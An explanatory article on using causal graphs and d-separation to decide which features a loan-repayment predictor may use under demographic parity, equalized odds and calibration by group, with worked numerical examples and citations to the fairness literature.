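# Using causal graphs and d-separation to decide which features a fair predictor may use

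## Causal graphs, d-separation and three group-fairness criteria

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable in a problem and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright pioneered the approach in the 1920s, and from the 1980s computer scientists such as Judea Pearl worked out how to read statistical facts from the graph. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated predictions treat groups of people fairly, use causal graphs to decide which information a predictive model may take as input if its predictions are to meet some standard of fairness with respect to race, sex, religion or another protected attribute.

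Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay their loans. It has records of past loans, each with a label Y (repaid or not) and several features: credit rating, income, postcode, the loan's interest rate, and perhaps browsing history. A model uses features to make a prediction Ŷ. The protected attribute A is race in this case. The lender has to decide which features the model may use.

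Deleting the protected attribute A and keeping the rest falls short as a fairness policy because other features also encode A, as Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) explain in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. This policy, called fairness through unawareness, is most people's first idea. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other attributes, and a model that never receives those columns may appear not to discriminate. However, a first name or hair length nearly reveals a person's sex. Postcode, language usage and grade average also allow a model to partly infer race or sex, even though they predict many things a lender might legitimately care about.

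A model can infer the sensitive attribute A by combining many features that are each only weakly correlated with it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex. If two groups are the same size and the averages of a normally distributed feature differ between them by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best guess of someone's group from that feature is right about 54% of the time. With a hundred independent features of the same kind, the figure rises to 84%, and with four hundred it reaches 98%. If A helped to predict Y and someone removes it, training for accuracy will tend to combine the remaining features into a substitute for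 A, and the new model may be effectively the same as the old one.

Deleting A can also do harm when the other features do not reveal it. Barocas et al. mention medication, where the right treatment sometimes depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause. Baer et al. add that when a feature means different things in different groups, a model with access to A can be fairer than one without it. So besides checking whether a feature is A itself, the lender needs to know whether it carries information about A, and by what route.

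### The parts of a graph

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to introduce the vocabulary, and a cut-down version of it will do here:

gas knob → flame → meat cooked

An arrow from one variable to another means, roughly, that changing the first could change the second if everything else in the graph were held fixed. Whether an arrow belongs between two variables therefore depends on which other variables the graph includes. If we add "gas level" between the knob and the flame, the knob is no longer a direct cause of the flame, even though the grill hasn't changed. The graph must also be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

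The knob is a root node because no arrow enters it. The flame and the meat are its descendants because following arrows forwards from the knob leads to both. The flame is a mediator between the knob and the meat because the knob affects the meat through it. In fairness problems, A is usually a root, and a mediator is a variable through which A affects Y. Much of the argument about a feature depends on whether it is a mediator or only a descendant of A.

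Correlation can also arise without either variable affecting the other:

barometer ← air pressure → rain

A falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't cause it, so pushing the needle down by hand won't make it rain. The two are associated because air pressure affects both. In a causal graph, a path may run with or against the arrows, and this one runs from the barometer back to air pressure and then forward to rain. It is a backdoor path, meaning that it starts with an arrow into the first variable and carries association without causation from the first variable to the second. Similarly, if a feature is connected to repayment only by a backdoor path through race, a lender that used it would be relying on a feature that predicts repayment without causing it.

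The remaining three-node pattern behaves in a way most people find odd at first. Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, imagines a graduate school that admits people who have either high grades or special musical talent:

high grades → admission ← musical talent

Admission is a collider, a node where two arrows on a path point into it. Suppose half of all applicants have high grades, half have musical talent, and the two are independent. Among admitted students, everyone with low grades is musically talented, because they could not have been admitted otherwise, while only half of those with high grades are. Looking only at admitted students therefore creates a negative correlation between grades and talent that does not exist among all applicants. Statisticians call this selection bias or Berkson's paradox.

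### The d-separation rule

Those three patterns are enough to determine whether two variables in any graph are independent given a set Z of other variables whose values are known. Z may be empty. The test that combines the patterns is called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). The version below follows the short definition in Hitchcock's *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* (2010).

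1. List every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows but never visiting a node twice.
2. On each path, mark the colliders among the nodes in between. All the other nodes in between are non-colliders.
3. Z blocks a path if it contains one of the path's non-colliders. Z also blocks a path that has a collider on it, provided that neither the collider nor any descendant of the collider is in Z.
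4. If Z blocks every path, the two variables are d-separated given Z. If even one path stays open, they are d-connected.

Conditioning on a variable, which means taking its value as known, therefore closes a path if the variable is a mediator or a common cause on that path, and opens the path if the variable is a collider.

Pearl's example has five nodes. The season affects whether it rains and whether the garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, which makes it slippery.

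season → rain → wet pavement → slippery

season → sprinkler → wet pavement

Two paths join rain and sprinkler. When no variables are known, the upper path, rain ← season → sprinkler, is open because it has no collider, and the lower path, rain → wet pavement ← sprinkler, is blocked because it has one. One open path is enough to make rain and sprinkler d-connected, so we should not expect them to be independent. A running sprinkler suggests a dry season and hence no rain.

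Including the season in Z blocks the upper path. The lower path stays blocked, so rain and sprinkler become d-separated. (Pearl assumes that someone sets the sprinkler in advance according to the season, without looking at the sky.) Adding the collider, wet pavement, to Z opens the lower path. If it is July and the pavement is wet, finding the sprinkler off makes rain much more likely. Learning that the pavement is slippery has the same effect as learning that it is wet, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider and so is evidence about it.

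Whether a node is a collider depends on the path. Wet pavement is a collider on the path between rain and sprinkler but a mediator on the path from rain to slipperiness, and conditioning on it d-separates rain from slipperiness.

Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a short tutorial, applies the rule to choosing inputs for a regression, which is closer to the lender's job. Its example has seven variables in a row, x – r – s – t – u – v – y, with arrows meeting head to head only at t, and an eighth variable, p, that is a descendant of t. When nothing is conditioned on, the collider at t separates the variables on its left from those on its right, so r alone does not help predict y. If an analyst predicts y from p, r and x together, including p conditions on a descendant of the collider. This opens the path through t, and r will generally have a nonzero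 coefficient. The coefficient of x will be exactly zero, because r lies between x and all the other variables. A variable's contribution to a prediction therefore depends on what else is in the model, and the analyst can work this out from the graph alone before collecting any data.

### From the drawing to the data

So far d-separation is a fact about a drawing. What ties it to probabilities is the Markov condition, under which the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor per node, the probability of that node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it):

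P(V1, …, Vn) = P(V1 | parents of V1) × … × P(Vn | parents of Vn)

In the sprinkler example, the joint distribution is P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. When this condition holds, d-separation implies independence, whatever the numbers in the factors are.

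The guarantee depends on the graph being correct. Pearl derives the Markov condition by assuming that the graph includes every variable that causes two or more of the others, and that every correlation has a causal explanation. A lender who leaves out a common cause of race and income, or of income and repayment, may infer an independence that does not exist. If a common cause is unmeasured, the usual remedy is to draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects. Its arrowheads count like any others when identifying colliders.

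D-connection supports a weaker conclusion than d-separation. If two variables are d-connected, Pearl's theorem implies only that they are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph, though he adds that they are dependent in almost all such distributions. To conclude that they are dependent in a particular case, one has to assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those d-separation implies.

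The assumption can fail when two paths cancel. Baer and his co-authors give an example with four variables, in which V1 affects V4 once through V2 and once through V3. The e's are independent noise terms. (The paper misprints the line for V3, but its result follows only if the line reads as below.)

V2 = 3·V1 + e2

V3 = 2·V1 + e3

V4 = −2·V2 + 3·V3 + e4

Raise V1 by one unit. V2 goes up by 3, which lowers V4 by 6. V3 goes up by 2, which raises V4 by 6. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

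V4 = −6·V1 − 2·e2 + 6·V1 + 3·e3 + e4 = 3·e3 − 2·e2 + e4

and V1 has dropped out. V4 is independent of V1 although two open paths connect them. The balance is delicate. Change the 2 in the second line to 2.1 and V4 depends on V1 again, with a coefficient of 0.3. It also holds only as long as nobody conditions on anything: among cases with the same value of V2, the path through V3 is left without its counterweight, and V4 rises with V1.

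Baer and his co-authors call such exact cancellation unusual "except when variables are carefully constructed to do so". That is reassuring for variables like rain and sprinklers, but a modeller constructs the prediction and can choose weights that make two influences cancel. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that the proof that d-connected variables are dependent in some distribution relies on freedom to choose the probabilities at every node. When a model is trained to be optimal, the rest of the graph and the training objective fix its output. Faithfulness is therefore a safer assumption about the world than about the model. A "pass" from the d-separation test can be trusted if the graph is right, while a "fail" means that the prediction will depend on A unless someone has made the influences cancel or the model happens to ignore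 the feature.

### Three criteria

The lender separately chooses which variables should be independent of each other, and there are three standard options. In each, a and b stand for any two groups, and Y = 1 means that the applicant repays.

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), or Ŷ ⊥ A

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". If the lender approves everyone with a positive prediction, the same share of each group gets a loan. A common relaxation requires only that the lower approval rate be at least some fraction of the higher one. Some writers connect a fraction of 80% with a rule of thumb in American discussions of discrimination law.

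Equalized odds asks for equal rates among people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1, or Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

The bar means "given". With y = 1, the equation means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and with y = 0, it means the same for people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in 2016 because they thought demographic parity was flawed. A lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If the groups repay at different rates, parity also rules out a perfect prediction, which equalized odds always allows.

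Calibration by group asks that a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. When Ŷ is a probability between 0 and 1:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = p, A = a) = p for every score p and every group a

Under calibration, 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay in each group. The corresponding independence statement is Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, which means that once the score is known, race gives no further help in predicting repayment. This condition is very slightly weaker than calibration. If 80% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay in every group, independence holds but calibration does not, and relabelling 0.7 as 0.8 restores calibration. Barocas and his co-authors prove that such a relabelling always exists, so the two conditions are equivalent in practice for choosing features.

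A model can satisfy one criterion and fail the others, as an invented example shows. Take 100 applicants from group a, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group b, of whom 50 would. In both groups, a model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so equalized odds holds exactly. The model approves 72 + 4 = 76 people in group a and 45 + 10 = 55 in group b, so demographic parity fails. The 80% version fails too, since group b's approval rate is 72% of group a's. Among those approved, 95% of group a and 82% of group b would repay, so a positive prediction implies a different chance of repayment in each group, and calibration by group fails. Equalized odds and calibration by group conflict in all but special cases.

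All three criteria depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, not on which features the model used or how it arrived at its output. Hardt et al. noted that such criteria can therefore fail to distinguish a procedure most people would find fair from one they would find unfair.

### The prediction as a node

Ashurst and colleagues, like Baer and his co-authors, add the prediction Ŷ to the graph as an ordinary node whose parents are the model's input features. Choosing features therefore means choosing which arrows to draw into Ŷ. A model that uses credit rating and postcode has an arrow from each into Ŷ. If the lender drops postcode, it erases that arrow but leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, because postcode still has the same effects in the world.

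No arrow leaves Ŷ because we assume that the prediction does not influence the outcome. This is not always harmless. For example, a university that predicts which students will drop out and then helps them violates this assumption.

With Ŷ in place each criterion turns into a question about paths. Demographic parity holds if Ŷ and A are d-separated with nothing conditioned on, and equalized odds holds if they are d-separated given Y. For both, the lender can examine the features one at a time. Any path from A to Ŷ has to arrive through one of the chosen features, and at that feature the last arrow points away, towards Ŷ, so the feature is not a collider on that path. The path is open exactly when the stretch from A to the feature is open. It follows that Ŷ is d-separated from A if and only if every chosen feature is, and the same goes for d-separation given Y. (If the lender uses A itself,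 the direct arrow from A to Ŷ is a path with nothing in between, and no conditioning can block it.)

Checking correlations one feature at a time gives no such assurance. Let A and X1 be independent fair coin tosses, and let X2 record whether they match. Each feature alone is independent of A, since a match is equally likely whichever way A lands. A lender who screens each feature separately against A will therefore pass both, but a model that uses both can recover A perfectly. The graph has an arrow from A to X2, so the d-separation test flags X2. This is another failure of faithfulness, because X2 is independent of A despite the arrow, but in this case the cautious verdict is correct.

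Calibration by group holds if A and Y are d-separated given Ŷ. Arrows only enter Ŷ, so it can sit on a path between A and Y only as a collider, and conditioning on it may open paths but cannot close any. Baer and his co-authors point out that if race and repayment are d-connected before conditioning, no choice of arrows into Ŷ will d-separate them. A score can still satisfy the criterion through the particular function it computes from its features, for instance by preserving all the information in a feature that itself d-separates A from Y.

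## Loan repayment under demographic parity: hair colour, credit rating and interest rate

Suppose the lender chooses demographic parity, so its predictions must be independent of race. Baer and colleagues consider three possible inputs in the following graph:

race → hair colour

race → credit rating → repayment

interest rate → repayment

Race affects hair colour, which affects no other variable in the graph. Race also affects the applicant's credit rating, which affects repayment. The interest rate affects repayment because a more expensive loan is harder to pay off. The graph has no arrow directly from race to repayment, so race affects repayment only through the credit rating.

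### The descendant rule

Race is a root node in this graph and the lender conditions on nothing, so the features d-connected to race are exactly its descendants. Every path from race starts with an outgoing arrow. If all the later arrows also point away from race, the path has no collider, so it is open and leads to a descendant. Otherwise, the first arrow that points back towards race meets the previous arrow head to head. The node where they meet is a collider, and it blocks the path because the lender conditions on nothing. The same argument applies to any root A when nothing is conditioned on.

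Chiappa and Isaac (2019) make the same point about any variable A in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. A path that leaves A by an outgoing arrow is either causal or blocked by a collider. The only other paths are backdoor paths, which a root does not have.

A prediction is d-separated from A if and only if each of its inputs is, so a model satisfies demographic parity if none of its inputs are descendants of A. If we assume faithfulness and the model's output depends on each of its inputs, it satisfies demographic parity only if none of them are descendants of A.

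The rule applies only if A is a root, which we can sometimes ensure by including more attributes in A. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, assume that every parent of a protected attribute is also protected. If race is protected and the mother's race is one of its causes, the mother's race also belongs in A.

For the loan graph, the rule gives these verdicts:

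| Feature | Path from race | Why it predicts repayment | Usable under demographic parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | race → hair colour (open) | Only because race does | No |
| Credit rating | race → credit rating (open) | It affects repayment | No |
| Interest rate | race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate (blocked) | It affects repayment | Yes |

(Baer and his co-authors once write "hair color" where they mean the interest rate, but their graph leaves no doubt about which feature passes.)

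A model that uses only the interest rate is fair, but it uses no information about the applicants. It can tell risky loans from safe ones, but it gives the same prediction to everyone offered the same rate. It is also fair only if the graph has no arrow from credit rating to interest rate. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Hendren, Bakker and colleagues (2025) linked credit records for more than 25 million Americans to census and tax data. They found that Black people have much lower credit scores by their mid-twenties, and that lower scores go with higher interest rates. If a lender sets its rates this way, the graph needs that arrow. The interest rate then becomes a descendant of race, and none of the three features passes. The interest rate would pass if the lender charged everyone the same advertised rate and changed it from month to month.

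### Hair colour: prediction through the back door

Hair colour has no effect on repayment, but the two are associated through a backdoor path:

hair colour ← race → credit rating → repayment

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each. In group a, 80% would repay, and in group b, 60% would. Hair type 1 occurs in 90% of group a and 10% of group b, and everyone else has type 2. Within each group, hair type is independent of repayment.

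In group a, 80% of people with either hair type would repay, and in group b, 60% would. Of the 1,000 people with type 1 hair, 900 belong to group a and 100 to group b, so 720 + 60 = 780 would repay. Of the 1,000 with type 2 hair, 100 belong to group a and 900 to group b, so 80 + 540 = 620 would. The whole gap between 78% and 62% comes from race, but a lender that looks only at hair might conclude that hair is informative.

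If this lender requires at least a 70% chance of repayment, it approves everyone with type 1 hair and refuses everyone else. It therefore approves 90% of group a and 10% of group b, a gap of 80 percentage points, although the groups' repayment rates differ by only 20 points. The lender refuses 540 members of group b who would have repaid. Baer and his co-authors describe a model like this as using a noisy version of race.

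Once the lender knows the credit rating, hair colour adds no information about repayment, because the rating is a non-collider on the only path between the two. Khodadadian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure a feature's usefulness by how much information about the label is lost by dropping the feature while keeping A and all the other features. In graphs where A affects the label only through the features, and no feature is an effect of the label, this loss is zero exactly when the feature is not a direct cause of the label.

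A lender with a full credit rating loses no accuracy by ignoring hair colour. Hair colour becomes tempting to use when the rating is unavailable, and demographic parity rules out using the rating. But hair colour can't improve predictions under demographic parity, because any part of it that is independent of race is also independent of repayment.

### Credit rating: subtracting the group mean

The credit rating is a mediator between race and repayment. It is the most useful of the three features, and the rule excludes it all the same. However, Baer and his co-authors show that the lender can keep part of its information by splitting the rating into two parts: the average rating of the applicant's racial group, and the applicant's distance from that average. If the distance has the same distribution in every group, it is independent of race. In the graph it becomes a separate root node:

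race → credit rating ← distance from group mean → prediction

The credit rating is now a collider between race and the distance, so the prediction is d-separated from race.

Suppose that ratings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group b and mean 1 in group a. With a single cut-off at 0.5, the lender approves 31% of group b and 69% of group a. If the lender instead subtracts each group's mean from its ratings and puts the cut-off at 0, it approves 50% of each group. On the original scale, the cut-off is now 0 for group b and 1 for group a, so someone from group b with a rating of 0.2 gets a loan while someone from group a with a rating of 0.8 does not.

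Subtracting the mean is enough only when the groups' ratings are equally spread out. If the standard deviation in group a were 2, a cut-off at 1 on the adjusted rating would approve 16% of group b and 31% of group a. The lender could correct for this by using each applicant's rank within their own group.

The adjustment also needs race (A) at prediction time, because the lender has to know which mean to subtract, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act may forbid using it. A graph of the model's actual inputs has one arrow into the prediction from race and another from the credit rating, and both fail the d-separation test. The model satisfies demographic parity only because the two influences cancel. Belonging to group a raises the average rating by one point and the model subtracts that point, so the violation of faithfulness is deliberate.

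Some methods try to avoid the problem by using the protected attribute in training but not in the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tried one of these on simulated data about 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. The method brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by giving credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

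Lipton and his co-authors saw the same thing in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The method withdrew places from 43 students in the test data, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. They also prove that the most accurate rule satisfying demographic parity ranks people within each group by their chance of a positive label and gives each group its own cut-off. The group-mean adjustment is a rule of this kind if the lender's adjusted ratings put people in the right order within each group. So if a lender insists on demographic parity, using race openly is more accurate, and better for the best-qualified members of the disadvantaged group, than leaving the model to infer it from other features.

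### An accurate rating and a biased one

The adjustment's drawbacks depend on why the groups' ratings differ. In the original graph the rating is accurate, meaning two applicants with the same rating are equally likely to repay, whatever their race. Baer and his co-authors call the adjustment in this case a special modification for the benefit of one group, probably a disadvantaged one.

Suppose the chance of repayment rises with the rating along the cumulative normal curve, from 50% at a rating of 0 to 69% at 0.5 and 84% at 1. With 100 applicants in each group, the lender makes 100 loans under either rule. Moving from the single cut-off to the adjusted one takes about 19 loans from members of group a with ratings between 0.5 and 1, whose average chance of repaying is 77%. It gives those loans to members of group b with ratings between 0 and 0.5, whose average chance is 60%. As a result,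 about three more of the 100 loans end in default.

In the other case the rating itself is biased:

race → credit rating ← true creditworthiness → repayment

Here the two groups are equally creditworthy, and the rating agency in effect adds a point to everyone in group a. Race and repayment are now d-separated, because the only path between them has a collider at the credit rating. Subtracting the group mean removes the agency's error and leaves true creditworthiness. If the chance of repayment follows the same curve as before, but as a function of true creditworthiness, the same 19 loans move from people with an average repayment chance of 40% to people with an average chance of 60%. The lender then has nearly four fewer defaults than with a single cut-off. No other model based on race and the rating could do better, so demographic parity does not reduce accuracy.

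The descendant rule excludes the raw rating in both graphs, so it cannot tell the lender which situation it is in. Repayment records can help. If the rating is accurate, people with equal ratings repay equally often in both groups. If it is biased against group b, members of group b repay more often than members of group a with the same rating. At a rating of 0.5 in the example, the figures would be 69% and 31%. (The credit rating is a collider in the second graph, so conditioning on it connects race with repayment.)

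American credit scores do not fit the second graph well. *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black borrowers fall behind on their debts more often than others with the same score. A simple penalty on their scores would produce the reverse. In a later version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) attribute the gaps in scores mainly to differences in delinquency that emerge in young adulthood. But the original graph does not fit either, since it implies equal repayment at equal scores. Race seems to be connected to repayment by some route that the score does not capture.

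A score can also be inaccurate without being shifted up or down for a whole group. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and it improved these groups' standing. Subtracting a group mean would not fix such errors, because it does not change the order of applicants within each group.

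### The case against demographic parity and the replies

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) is the best-known criticism of demographic parity. It raises the two objections given earlier, that demographic parity allows a lender to select carelessly in one group and that even a perfect prediction can fail it. The lender may be careless without malice, simply because it has little data on that group.

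They estimated how much profit demographic parity costs a lender, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers. They assumed that the lender makes money on an applicant whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%. The lender earns 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off, and 69.8% with a separate cut-off for each race, chosen so that the same share of every group qualifies. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people found it much harder than others to qualify under the single cut-off. Demographic parity reversed this.

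Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised related objections in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). A lender could deliberately approve unqualified members of a group so that it could later cite their defaults as a reason to refuse the group. Demographic parity also doesn't constrain approval rates within subsets of a group, so a lender could satisfy it while rejecting every member from one part of town.

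Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments in both papers and judged the case against demographic parity "rather weak". The criterion permits careless selection, as the objection says, but a lender has no reason to select carelessly. The group-mean adjustment approves the highest-rated half of each group, and a lender that wants to be repaid would do the same. This reply is weaker when a lender has too little data to rank one of the groups well.

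The objection that demographic parity rules out perfect predictions depends on which loan graph is right. It holds if the rating is accurate and the groups repay at different rates. But if the rating is biased and the groups are equally creditworthy, repayment is independent of race, so a perfect prediction satisfies demographic parity.

Sorelle Friedler and colleagues named the two assumptions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded features reflect people's real qualities, and "we're all equal" means that the groups do not differ in those qualities, even if their records do. They argue that imposing demographic parity is unfair under the first assumption and prevents discrimination when the second holds and the records are biased. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), Yeom and Tschantz similarly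 find that "we're all equal" supports demographic parity and "what you see is what you get" supports equalized odds.

Demographic parity has another advantage when repayment records are unreliable, because it does not use the label. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists credit among the areas where this matters. Unreliable records also weaken the check on the rating described above, which depends on recorded repayment being accurate.

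The case is harder when the rating is accurate but the reason for the gap is unjust. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which women have worse repayment records than men. The records may be biased because lenders have been more lenient with men who paid late. Or they may be accurate, because women are more often single parents and find it harder to repay. One can argue that women are no more responsible for the second cause than for the first, so a lender should correct for both. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes how to do this by training the model on the data as they are, then removing the bias from a feature such as income when making predictions, so that the model treats applicants as if the disadvantage had never occurred.

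Hertweck and her co-authors do not think the argument works as a general rule. They point out that some differences in people's circumstances are not unjust and that theories of justice disagree about which ones are, and they give counterexamples even for unjust differences. In Chiappa and Isaac's graphical version of the condition, demographic parity is appropriate when every causal path from A to Y is unfair. A lender who regards the path through credit rating as legitimate would want to keep the rating, as a university might keep test scores.

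Demographic parity can also harm borrowers, because it gives a single parent a better chance of getting the loan without making the loan any easier to repay. With the accurate rating, about eight of the 19 extra loans to group b end in default, and a default damages the borrower's rating.

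## The same loans under equalized odds and calibration

Suppose the same lender switches from demographic parity to equalized odds. Its predictions may now differ between racial groups overall, but they must be independent of race among people who repay and among people who default. The important part of the graph is

race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

with hair colour as a separate effect of race.

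### All three features fail

Race has direct arrows to hair colour and credit rating. Conditioning cannot block a direct arrow, so both features fail under equalized odds, as they did under demographic parity. The interest rate passed under demographic parity because the collider at repayment blocked its only path to race. Equalized odds conditions on repayment, which opens that path, so the interest rate fails too. Baer and colleagues conclude that if the graph is faithful, no prediction based on these features can satisfy equalized odds.

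Suppose 80% of group a and 40% of group b have good credit. In each group, half of the applicants with good credit and half of those with bad credit have a low interest rate. An applicant repays if they have good credit, a low rate or both. In group a, 20% have bad credit and half of those have a high rate, so 10% default and 90% repay. In group b, 30% default and 70% repay.

A lender that approves everyone with a low rate approves 50% of each group, and all of them repay. Per 100 applicants in each group, it approves 50 of the 90 who would repay in group a and 50 of the 70 in group b. The true positive rate, the share of repayers the lender approves, is therefore 56% in group a and 71% in group b. The rule uses nothing related to race, but repayers in group b are less likely to have good credit, so a larger share of them repay because of a low rate.

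No other useful rule with equal approval rates could have done better. If a fraction p of a group repays, the lender approves a share of the group equal to

p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

where the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. If both rates are the same in two groups but p differs, the approval rates can match only if the true and false positive rates are equal. The lender would then approve repayers no more often than defaulters. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same for scores. Saravanakumar (2020), in *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, explains it with a graph: if race and the prediction are both connected to repayment but not to each other, repayment must be a collider between them.

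### Noise in the label

Conditioning on repayment does not make the credit rating independent of race, because repayment does not reveal the rating exactly. Repayment also depends on things like illness and job loss, which Baer and colleagues represent as random noise. People who repay therefore have a range of ratings, and that range differs by race.

The example above has no such noise, so a lender that uses both credit and interest rate can predict repayment perfectly. A perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds even though both of its inputs fail the d-separation test. This is another failure of faithfulness, and with a little noise equalized odds no longer holds. Suppose people with good credit or a low rate repay 90% of the time, and people with neither repay 20% of the time. The lender approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second.

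| Per 100 applicants | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | 81 | 63 |
| Approved, default | 9 | 7 |
| Refused, would repay | 2 | 6 |
| Refused, would default | 8 | 24 |
| True positive rate | 98% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 23% |

The lender treats applicants with the same chance of repaying alike, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high in group a. Few people in group a have neither advantage, so most of the group's defaulters had good prospects but were unlucky. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel call this kind of problem infra-marginality and, like Baer and colleagues, consider equalized odds a poor criterion because of it.

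They think the problem affects most predictions, because people usually predict the future from features that help cause it. The problem does not arise when the label causes the feature, as when being a programmer leads someone to visit a programming website.

### Forcing equalized odds with added noise

The lender can still satisfy equalized odds if it uses race and makes the influences cancel. Baer and colleagues show how to do this with normally distributed variables. Let X be the credit rating and Y a continuous measure of repayment. In group a, X has mean μₐ and variance σₐ². In every group, Y = βX + noise with variance σ².

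Suppose we know someone's group and Y, and want to estimate X. The group gives us an estimate μₐ with variance σₐ². Repayment gives us another estimate, Y/β, with variance σ²/β². For normal variables, we combine the two by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The weight on Y/β is

ρₐ = β²σₐ² / (β²σₐ² + σ²)

which is also the share of the variation in repayment within group a that the rating explains. It follows that

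mean of X given Y and a = (1 − ρₐ)·μₐ + ρₐ·Y/β

variance of X given Y and a = σ²·ρₐ/β²

(The paper leaves out the β² in the variance, but its final rule is correct.)

Both the mean and the variance depend on race, so the lender has to correct both. It first computes

R = β·(X − (1 − ρₐ)·μₐ) / ρₐ

Given Y, the mean of R is now Y in every group. The variance of R is (β/ρₐ)² × σ²ρₐ/β² = σ²/ρₐ, which is still larger in groups where the rating explains less. To equalise the variances, the lender adds random noise to the predictions for every group except the one with the largest variance. If c is the largest 1/ρₐ across groups, the noise added for group a has variance (c − 1/ρₐ)·σ². Given Y, R then has mean Y and variance cσ² whatever the person's race, so equalized odds holds.

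For example, let β and σ be 1. Suppose ratings have mean 1 and variance 1 in group a, and mean 0 and variance 3 in group b. The rating explains half the variation in repayment in group a and three quarters in group b. The lender predicts 2X − 1 for members of group a, and 4X/3 plus noise with variance 2/3 for members of group b. Two applicants with a rating of 0 have the same expected repayment, 0, but the lender predicts −1 for the one in group a and 0 on average for the one in group b. At a rating of 2, the expected repayment is 2, but the lender predicts 3 in group a and about 2.7 on average in group b.

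The mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a lender that predicts βX. The lender can recover some accuracy by shrinking R towards the overall average, because any function of R also satisfies equalized odds. With groups of equal size, the error falls to about 1.24. But the lender still adds noise to the predictions it could make most accurately. Baer and colleagues compare this to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a society that handicaps talented people.

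The normal distribution makes the construction unusually easy. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, studied a similar linear model in which at most one of the two noise terms is normal. They proved that, under mild conditions, no weighted sum of race and rating satisfies equalized odds unless it ignores the rating. More generally, a deterministic prediction can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions, but a randomized one nearly always can. They also caution against using randomness in high-stakes decisions. Small, Sokol and colleagues, in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, similarly warn that adjusting a model's outputs to achieve group fairness can make it treat similar individuals differently.

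Yes-or-no decisions also often need randomness to satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues give each group two cut-offs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. In their credit-score data, this earned 80.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 69.8% under demographic parity. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that equalises only the true positive rate, needs no randomness and earned 92.8%. Equalized odds earns less because the lender has to classify every group as badly as the one it classifies worst.

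### Calibration by group

Calibration by group requires race and repayment to be independent given the prediction. The credit rating lies on the only path from race to repayment, and conditioning on it blocks that path. If the lender's prediction is an invertible function of the rating, conditioning on the prediction is the same as conditioning on the rating, so a predictor that uses only the rating meets the requirement.

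The function has to preserve the rating's information. Suppose people with low, medium and high ratings repay 40%, 70% and 90% of the time, and the lender approves everyone with a medium or high rating. If the approved members of group a are 20 people with medium ratings and 60 with high ratings, 68 of the 80 repay, or 85%. If those in group b are 30 people with medium ratings and 10 with high ratings, 30 of the 40 repay, or 75%. The yes-or-no decision therefore violates the criterion even though the rating it is based on satisfies it.

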